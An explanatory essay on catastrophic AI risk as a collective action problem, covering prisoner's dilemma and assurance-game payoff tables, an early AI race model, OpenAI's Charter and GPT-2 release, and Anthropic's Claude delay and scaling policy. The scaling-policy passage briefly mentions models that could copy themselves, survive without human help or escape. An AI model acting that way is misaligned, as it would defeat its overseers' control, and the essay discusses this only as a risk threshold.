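# Catastrophic AI risk as a collective action problem, and whether one developer should hold back alone

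## Why catastrophic AI risk is called a collective action problem

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best-known American examples. These companies compete for customers, investment and researchers. Developers and their critics use "catastrophic risk" to mean the chance that AI causes mass death or a comparable disaster, either because someone misuses a model or because people lose control of one. Such a disaster would harm people everywhere, including the staff and owners of companies that had no part in causing it, while the extra revenue from moving fast goes mainly to whichever company is ahead.

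Social scientists call a situation a collective action problem when each party's own incentives lead to an outcome that all of them like less than one they could reach together. An early paper by three OpenAI researchers, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), applied the idea to AI. It argued that competition weakens each company's reasons to develop carefully, and that careful development becomes a collective action problem if the companies themselves would prefer less risk, as the researchers believed many do. The phrase later appeared in the industry's own documents, including Anthropic's safety policy in 2026. By July 2026 the idea had reached news headlines such as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*,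 a petition that said no lab could slow down alone and blamed "intense competitive pressure".

The label matters most to a company deciding whether to slow down even if others do not. Unilateral restraint means that one developer slows down, pauses or withholds a system with no assurance that others will do the same. Coordinated restraint means that several developers slow down or pause under a shared rule or agreement. If the danger is a collective action problem, unilateral restraint may set a company back a great deal and make the world only a little safer. The size of both effects depends on the kind of collective action problem, and people who use the phrase do not always mean the same kind.

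### Shared harm and private gain

An externality is a cost or benefit that a decision places on people outside it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. A failed brake can kill a pedestrian who never bought the car, and the manufacturer has too little reason to spend money on preventing that unless someone makes it pay. Customers, courts and regulators do so for most products, at least in part. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures might be too weak for AI, since buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is. The pressures are weaker still for catastrophes, because a lawsuit is a poor deterrent when the damages would exceed everything the company owns or the disaster would destroy the courts.

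Caution is also a greater disadvantage when being first matters a lot. Testing a model, studying its likely effects and being willing to abandon a project all take time and money. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that being first is not always an advantage, because a company that enters later can build on the front-runner's research and learn from how the market responds. They presented their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount.

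A lower chance of catastrophe is a public good. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) defined a public good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once anyone in the group has it. If one lab's caution makes the world safer, its rivals are safer too, even if they weren't cautious themselves. A lab can contribute to this good by slowing down, much as limiting one's own pollution counts as contributing to a public good in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. Free riding is enjoying the good without contributing. A lab may reason that if the others hold back, it gets most of the safety anyway, and if they don't, its own restraint won't save it, so it might as well race in either case.

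Olson's model case was a competitive market. The firms in an industry all want a high price, but each keeps selling more as long as an extra unit brings in more than it costs to make. The extra output lowers the price, and every firm earns less. A firm that foresaw this and cut its output alone would earn even less, because the price would still fall and it would have fewer goods to sell. AI developers have a similar fear about pausing alone.

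Unlike such a market, frontier AI has only a handful of companies, and Olson's most pessimistic conclusions concern large groups. In a small group, one member may get a large enough share of the benefit to provide the good alone, and the others then benefit too. The group still usually gets too little of the good, because that member stops once its own share of the benefit from a further improvement no longer covers the cost. Olson's theory therefore leaves room for one AI company to hold back purely out of self-interest, up to a point, if it has enough to lose.

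### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes "enough to lose" more exact. Its most famous case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a prosecutor offers the same deal to two accomplices held in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they get early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the payoffs rank T > R > P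 > S, where T is the temptation of defecting alone, R is the reward for joint cooperation, P is the punishment for joint defection, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone.

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each either races or holds back. The labs and numbers are invented for illustration. If there is no catastrophe, each lab expects 50 when both make the same choice, but when only one races, it expects 90 and the other 10. The probability of catastrophe is 5% if neither races, 15% if one does and 20% if both do. A catastrophe wipes out the prize, and each lab loses a further amount, L. A lab's expected payoff is therefore its expected share of the prize times the chance of no catastrophe, minus L times the chance of one. For example, if both hold back and L is 0, each expects 0.95 × 50 = 47.5.

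| Further loss L | Both hold back (each) | Lab that races alone | Lab that holds back alone | Both race (each) | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 76.5 | 8.5 | 40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 400 | 27.5 | 16.5 | −51.5 | −40 | Assurance game |
| 700 | 12.5 | −28.5 | −96.5 | −100 | Holding back is best whatever the other does |

When L is 0, racing is better for each lab whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a lab gets 76.5 by racing and 47.5 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 40 by racing and 8.5 by holding back. Both labs therefore race and get 40 each, although each would get 47.5 if both held back.

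The risk of catastrophe makes this a dilemma. Without it, each lab would get 50 whether both raced or both held back, so neither would have reason to regret racing. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who race even do better than two who hold back when there is no risk of disaster. Joint restraint gains each lab 7.5, but that figure excludes the benefit to everyone else. People outside the labs would see the chance of catastrophe fall from 20% to 5%, and nobody pays the labs for that. So even labs that cooperated with each other might accept more risk than the public would choose.

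### The assurance game

When L is 0, a lab loses only the prize in a catastrophe. If L is 400 instead, a lab that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, which yields 27.5, than by racing alone, which yields 16.5. A lab that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, which yields −40, than by holding back, which yields −51.5. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, in which joint restraint and a race are each stable once both labs expect them. With these numbers, a lab should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above about 51%.

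Thomas Schelling (1980) analyzed a game with this structure in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, with nuclear war in mind. He begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to. In Schelling's table, each side gets 1 if nobody attacks and 0 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. With these payoffs, the only reason to attack is fear that the other side will.

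He then gave each side a fixed chance of attacking anyway, through irrationality or by accident. When that chance was 20% for each side, peace was still the best choice for both, but at 80% the game became a prisoner's dilemma. For those payoffs, the threshold was 50%. A known chance below it changed neither side's decision, while one above it led both to attack. For AI labs, the equivalent of the irrational attacker is a rival that will race whatever anyone else does. Much of the argument about pausing is over whether such a rival exists.

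At L = 700, a lab does better by holding back whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 12.5 rather than −28.5 if the rival holds back, and −96.5 rather than −100 if the rival races. Olson allowed for this case. Holding back against a racing rival reduces the lab's expected winnings by 31.5, but it also lowers the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points, which reduces the lab's own expected loss by 35. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game at L = 290, and above L = 630 holding back is the better choice even against a racing rival.

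The remedy depends on which game the labs are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is unreliable without a penalty for breaking it, because each lab gains by defecting from a deal that the other keeps. In an assurance game, the labs mainly need good evidence that the other will hold back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would call a case where missing information is the only obstacle a coordination problem, and reserve "collective action problem" for conflicts of interest, but writers on AI seldom keep to that distinction.

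### Why people disagree about the game

Only L changes between the three rows of the table, while the prize, the rivalry and the effect of racing on the risk stay the same. So people who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma may differ from those who call it an assurance game partly over how bad a catastrophe would be for the players themselves. They may also differ over how likely it is. If L stays at 400 but the three probabilities are divided by five, to 1%, 3% and 4%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

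It is not obvious what L should include. A company's financial loss is limited to everything it has, but the people who run it could also lose their lives, and most of them presumably care what happens to everyone else. Askell and colleagues often treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They describe this as a kind of worst case, not as what they believe, and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) likewise assume that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of society's losses.

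Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that speeds up while the others hold back may capture the market, and one that holds back while the others speed up may become obsolete, so speeding up looks better in either case. Dasdan calls this plausible but does not claim to have established it in general. But Dasdan also cites a 2025 formal model in which the game is a prisoner's dilemma under only some assumptions, and a 2024 argument by Katzke and Futerman that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game.

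The two-lab example shows a tension in Dasdan's argument that even a likely winner should want joint restraint. Dasdan suggests that the danger could make winning worth less than nothing, which happens in the example once L passes 510. But racing alone already stops being attractive at 290. A catastrophe bad enough to make winning worth less than nothing therefore also removes the reason to race against a rival that is holding back, and the game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

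Those who favour racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, treat the pace of development as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a different objection to this view, arguing that racing is not in the racer's own interest because it raises several risks, its benefits may be smaller than they look, and it makes opponents more likely to race. The last reason does not fit the table, in which each lab's choice has no effect on the other's.

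The value of being first matters as much as the size of the disaster. Suppose a lone racer could expect only 55 of the prize instead of 90. Even with no extra loss (L = 0), racing alone would then bring 46.75, less than the 47.5 from joint restraint, so the labs would be in an assurance game. Askell and colleagues list a low advantage from defecting alone as one of five conditions that favour cooperation. The other four also fit the example. High trust is a lab's confidence that its rival will hold back. A large shared gain from cooperating raises the payoff when both hold back, low exposure raises the payoff of a lab that holds back alone, and a large shared loss from defecting lowers the payoff when both race.

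The outcome also depends on how racing adds to the risk. If L is 400 and the risk with only one lab racing is 10% instead of 15%, each lab would most prefer to race while the other holds back (41), but would rather hold back alone (−31) than have both race (−40). Game theorists call this a game of chicken, and the labs would disagree about which of them gets to race.

### What one lab's restraint changes

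With the example's original numbers, the risk is 20% when both labs race, 15% when one holds back and 5% when both do. One lab's restraint therefore achieves a third of the reduction that joint restraint does, five percentage points out of fifteen. The numbers are invented, so this fraction is not an estimate of what a real firm's restraint would achieve. Holding back alone can also lower the risk and still leave the lab worse off. With L at 400, a lab that holds back against a racing rival cuts the risk by a quarter but ends up 11.5 worse off, while the rival, which keeps racing, ends up 56.5 better off.

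The example also holds constant many factors that would change in practice. One firm's restraint can affect the total risk in at least five ways, some of which raise it and some of which lower it.

The most direct effect of one firm's pause is that the firm stops adding to the risk. How much risk this avoids depends on whether each developer contributes its own share or the most advanced model sets the level for everyone. Fudenberg and Koh assume the latter. On that assumption, a pause by the second-place firm removes no risk, while a pause by the leader holds the frontier still until the next firm reaches it. A developer's existing models can also remain dangerous while it pauses.

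When a leading developer slows down, its rivals' response is hard to predict. They may speed up because the lead is now within reach, or ease off because the leader's pace was driving them. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, all-out racing and mutual pacing (deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance) can each sustain itself. Askell and colleagues also remark that a front-runner with a long lead has less incentive to trade safety for speed. A leader that pauses until its rivals catch up may therefore be under more pressure to cut corners when it starts again.

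Restraint also gives safety work more time. Suppose the frontier is six months of full-speed development ahead of what safety methods can handle, and those methods advance at half that speed. Closing the gap would then take a one-year pause. The whole world benefits from that year only if the frontier does not advance during the pause. If rivals keep developing, the firm that paused still has time to secure its own models, and perhaps to work out methods that others can copy.

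A developer that falls behind also loses revenue, researchers, and probably some of its say over rules and industry norms. Whether that raises the total risk depends on who takes its place. In the example the labs are identical, so it makes no difference to anyone else which one wins. A lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals will believe it makes a large difference, and Axios reported a fear among American labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China. The lab may be right, but its belief is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going, and outsiders can't easily check it.

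Restraint is most useful as a signal in an assurance game, where a visible and costly pause can make a rival confident enough that holding back becomes its own best choice. Schelling noted that if the householder and the burglar could talk and check that they understood each other, they could agree not to shoot and neither would have a reason to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same pause gives the rival no reason to slow down, though governments and the public may still learn something from watching a company give up money over a danger it has described. A developer can also send the signal ahead of time by publishing a scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require. The policy can promise a pause outright or make a conditional commitment, for example to pause only if rivals hold back too.

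## 2013 to 2022: The first race models and the first promises to hold back

The two-lab example above allows only two choices, racing or holding back. In practice a developer can give up a little safety or a lot, and an early formal model of an AI race starts from that choice. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how far each competitor would cut its precautions to finish first. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. By 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back a language model, and OpenAI had promised to stop competing under certain conditions.

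### A race to build the first AI

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, while losing teams do no harm, whatever level of safety they chose.

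The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, which is decisive if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 but hardly worth the danger if they range from 0 to 10.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity measures what a team loses by coming second relative to what it loses in a disaster, so ordinary commercial rivalry can produce high enmity without any hatred. If one lab in the earlier example took the whole prize of 100, enmity would be 100/(100 + L), which is 1 when L is 0 and 0.2 when L is 400. A worse disaster therefore lowers enmity.

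The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The calculation is shortest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all n teams choose the same s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

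s × e/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(e × n),

with s never above 1. This shows why a crowded field is more dangerous. A team that would probably lose anyway risks little by cutting corners, while the boost to its chances is as large as ever.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the fewest precautions, since a weak team has little chance of winning if it is careful. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. For example, if the lead is 0.4, enmity is 1 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, the runner-up can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3, and would rather do that than lose. The leader has to lower its safety to 0.4, where the runner-up could win only by abandoning all precautions. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum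 of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues printed formulas and graphs but no table of results. For µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance never increases the danger in this model, but the other two patterns have exceptions. When µ and enmity are both low, full information can be safer than private information. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

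Armstrong and colleagues did not calculate what happens if the leader insists on complete safety whatever its rival does, but the same rules make this possible. Suppose there are two teams, both capabilities are public, and the lead is again 0.4. The runner-up now wins with a safety level just under 0.6, so the risk of disaster is about 40%. If the leader had raced, the risk would have been 60% at enmity 1 but only 20% at enmity 0.5. The leader's caution therefore cuts the risk by a third at enmity 1 but doubles it at enmity 0.5, and the leader loses the race in both cases. At the lower enmity, the leader would have been fairly careful anyway, so insisting on complete safety mostly just lets a less careful team win.

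That result depends on the runner-up taking full advantage, and there are few alternatives in the model. Teams choose a safety level once. Nobody can pause, see how a rival responds and then start again, or punish a rival for cheating. The leader's safety methods don't spread to anyone else. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that they went straight to the equilibrium without modelling how teams reach it, and that enmity could differ from one pair of teams to another. Some game models from 2025 and 2026 add repeated moves. The 2013 paper provides stronger evidence for the danger of close, crowded and hostile races than for what happens when a real company slows down.

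Armstrong and colleagues mostly suggested ways to change the race, such as building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams and steering research towards methods where teams gain little by being reckless. They also thought teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium when the situation was especially dangerous.

### Why companies might still cooperate

Six years later, Askell and colleagues doubted that AI development had a finish line. They argued that it might instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which companies would still have reason to hurry if the gaps between them were small. In their account, a company spends money on safety until the next dollar would bring a better return elsewhere. A race makes speed more valuable, so the company reaches that point sooner. When one company cuts safety to move faster, the others expect to fall behind and cut theirs too, and this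 can continue until even the winner gains very little.

Drug companies also want to reach the market early, yet they don't usually eliminate safety testing. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that outside pressure had set a minimum level of safety in established industries. In 2019 few rules applied specifically to AI, and companies could move to another country to avoid strict ones. Developers could also misjudge the dangers of their own systems. An overconfident company would spend too little on safety even without a competitor, and an agreement among rivals would not correct that.

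By cooperation the paper means something weaker than a pause: each company keeps its safety spending at an acceptable level and goes on competing in everything else. Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates. A company should cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. The five conditions that favour cooperation each make this inequality easier to satisfy. With the earlier example's payoffs at L = 400, it produces the threshold of about 51%.

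In reality p is not fixed. If a company visibly trusts its rival more, the rival has reason to return the trust, and suspicion builds in the same way. Cooperation is especially hard for two front-runners close together, because each could gain a lot from defecting and knows that the other could too. Repetition helps, since a company that defects now can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues noted that this can give a repeated prisoner's dilemma payoffs more like those of an assurance game, so payoff tables for a single choice probably make cooperation look harder than it is. They added that if AI advances so fast that one round settles most of the outcome, the developers are nearly back in the single game.

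A company can also retaliate only if it notices that its rival has cheated. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis assumed companies would notice, and that it treated cooperation as all or nothing, although companies can cooperate partially. Outside enforcement may help. Askell and colleagues compared two US schemes for industry self-regulation, the chemical industry's Responsible Care and the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme as more successful, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties.

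In the 2013 model, knowing more about rivals' capabilities usually raises the danger. Askell and colleagues wanted companies to be more transparent about their intentions and conduct, so that they could trust each other. These positions are compatible in principle, because a company could let outsiders inspect its safety work without revealing how close it is to its next model. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy could get in the way of agreements.

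### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Askell and colleagues cited one company promise aimed directly at the race, made by their own employer, OpenAI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

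This conditional commitment is a good one under the 2013 model, because a team that joins the leader reduces the number of competitors and removes the leader's reason to cut corners against it. But a careless rival, which is more dangerous to have in the lead, would not qualify for OpenAI's help. The Charter also named no outside judge to decide which projects were safety-conscious or how close they were to success. Until the commitment was triggered, OpenAI intended to keep up with its competitors, because it maintained in the same document that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence.

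Whether the promise still stands is unclear. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), published five new principles in *Our principles*, and none of them includes the clause. Euronews (2026) reported in a heading that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the guide for its policy agenda. But Altman's post did not withdraw the Charter, and a copy of the Charter page from 24 June 2026 still contains the promise word for word. The nearest equivalent in the new principles is Altman's forecast that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean coordinated restraint, but the forecast sets no condition for when it would begin and does not commit OpenAI to helping a rival win.

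### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's first well-known act of restraint came less than a year after the Charter and addressed a much smaller danger. GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a small version and a technical paper instead. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

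Larger versions followed in May and August, and The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the release of the full model on 5 November. By August, OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the model OpenAI was withholding.

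Several of these groups also held back. The company Hugging Face kept its largest conversational model private, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator, GROVER, in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, also described two student replications that ended differently. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. In an *Addendum* evaluating the model, Leahy wrote that it might still save someone computing power in building a better one, and that releasing it would undercut the argument for restraint.

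In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, made the opposite choice and, with colleagues, released a replication of the full GPT-2 model. It cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, and the two students had no previous experience in language modelling. In *OpenGPT-2*, the team argued that withholding the model achieved little because so many people could replicate it, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. They had also tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators about technical details, without success.

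That August, OpenAI had summed up its experience as "Coordination is difficult, but possible", and noted that nobody had yet released a full-size model. The Brown release later that month shows how fragile restraint over publication is. Even if three or four groups keep a model private, a single release by another makes it available to everyone, so the least cautious group determines the result. Restraint over training is different, because a group that stays out of a race at least doesn't add a competitor.

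Communication was poor even among researchers who wanted to cooperate. Solaiman and colleagues reported that OpenAI largely couldn't find out how far other groups' replications had progressed, and that before February it hadn't known whether or how soon other labs would publish similar systems. They urged labs to experiment with ways to communicate, because the effect of one lab's decision to publish often depends on what the others decide. The Charter's promise, which depends on a rival's chance of success over two years, is also hard to apply if nobody can learn what the rival has built.

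It is harder to tell whether the nine-month delay prevented any harm. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not see every threat. Larger models were already available by then, and the company finished its staged release mainly to provide a test case. In 2026 Altman called the original fear "a misplaced worry", though one that led OpenAI to its later strategy of releasing models step by step and learning from how people used them. Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 and later moved to Anthropic, was less dismissive. Quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he compared the episode to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. Willison noted that training a GPT-2-class model then cost about $20.

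### Anthropic's delay of Claude

The next case was much closer to the problem in the race models. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company decided to use Claude for safety research before offering it to the public, and began releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It also said that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress.

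Amodei later gave more weight to the risk of a race. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for *TIME*, describes how Amodei decided in the summer of 2022 not to release a chatbot more powerful than anything he had seen, partly to avoid starting a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Perrigo estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told him, "but it's not totally clear-cut."

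Amodei sounded more confident in podcast remarks that Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reported in February 2026. According to NDTV, he called the delay "very commercially expensive" and thought Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. He suggested that in return "probably the world gained a few months".

Holding Claude back could have postponed the race by little more than a few months, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Even that assumes Claude would have set off the same rush, which is uncertain for a product from a start-up with roughly 50 employees. The more attention Claude would have drawn, the more Anthropic gave up by waiting and the more the world gained. The estimates of that gain come from the person who made the decision, and nobody can check what would have happened otherwise.

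After the delay, Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and a year later it was selling a model that Perrigo described as, by some measures, the most capable available. Some critics told Perrigo that building such models increased the competitive pressure, however carefully Anthropic behaved. Amodei compared the 2022 decision to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes them for acting responsibly. He wanted to change the incentives so that the dilemma disappeared, and hoped that published safety commitments would push competitors to make their own. In March 2023, Anthropic had said it planned to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards.

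## 2023 to 2025: Anthropic's promise to pause if safeguards fell behind

The same month, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to spend at least six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange one quickly. The labs would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) explained that the institute was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products.

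This was a call for coordinated restraint. A lab that joined would not have lost ground if the others joined too and it could check on them. No such pause followed. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), published on 21 September, reported more than 30,000 signatures and pointed to hearings in the US Congress and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. One signatory, the psychologist Gary Marcus, said that no new laws had passed. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that AI companies acknowledged the potential need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" it might happen.

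Two days earlier, Anthropic had given a partial answer in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which set out when the company would stop training new models. This promise bound only Anthropic and depended on what its models could do, whereas the open letter had proposed a pause of fixed length for everyone. The nonprofit ARC Evals, now called METR, had developed the general idea of such policies.

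### How version 1.0 worked

Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophes that a model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, poses no meaningful risk of catastrophe. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving information about biological weapons that is too unreliable to be useful. Anthropic put Claude 2 at this level and thought other leading models probably belonged there too. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, but promised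 to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level had two sets of safeguards. The first addressed the danger of merely possessing a model, since someone might steal it or it might escape, and Anthropic had to have them in place before training such a model. The second addressed the danger of people using the model and had to be ready before release. At ASL-3, the first set required security strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model, and even a state would have to spend heavily to do so. The second required that world-class experts try, probably for dozens of hours on each topic, to get significant help from the model with a catastrophic attack, and fail.

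The promise to pause followed from these rules. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures. The policy was more explicit: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The "and/or" reflects the two sets of safeguards. Anthropic would have to stop training if the security measures were missing, but would only have to delay the launch if just the release safeguards were missing. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the RSP and said the company was adopting the protocols "unilaterally".

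Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power that a model's training would have required without any improvement in methods. The company designed the tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from real danger. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the danger point by a factor of 1.5.

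If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the warning proved false, it could write a new test and resume training. If the danger was real and close, the company would not resume training until it had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. If the model had already reached that level, Anthropic would lock it down and decide whether to delete it.

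Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would have kept the models they already had, so a pause would not have cut off its existing income. The larger cost would have come later, as rivals released better models.

### What Anthropic could do if rivals raced ahead

In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic said it measured a model's danger against a world without other companies' language models. Otherwise, a company could call its own dangerous model harmless because a rival had already released a similar one, which Anthropic feared would lead to a "race to the bottom". It wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

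The one exception was for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, and if AI would help to stop it. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. A commercial rival that was merely less careful would not have qualified.

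Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) has a much broader exception, again in a footnote. It applies if another frontier developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that in that case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 repeat this exception word for word.

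The two exceptions have different justifications. In 2023, Anthropic would have loosened its rules to help stop a catastrophe. From 2024, it could loosen them because its own restraint would no longer prevent much. The same reasoning applies to a lab in the earlier two-lab example whose rival races regardless. There, one lab's restraint cut the risk from 20% to 15%, and holding back against a racing rival was the better choice when the further loss, L, was above 630. If restraint cut the risk only to 19%, L would have to be above 3,190.

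The 2024 clause is hard to reconcile with the 2023 footnote about other companies' dangerous models, although Anthropic did not abandon that footnote entirely. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 still measured the danger of weapons misuse against the online resources of 2023. So a rival's release could not make Claude count as less dangerous, but it could reduce the safeguards Anthropic required of itself.

The clause made the promise conditional. If Anthropic reached a threshold first, it would have to hold back until its safeguards were ready, but it was free to reconsider if a careless rival was close behind. It was therefore firmly committed to a pause only while it kept its lead over such rivals. Anthropic would also have judged for itself how close the rival was and whether its safeguards were good enough, and outsiders would have had trouble checking either judgement.

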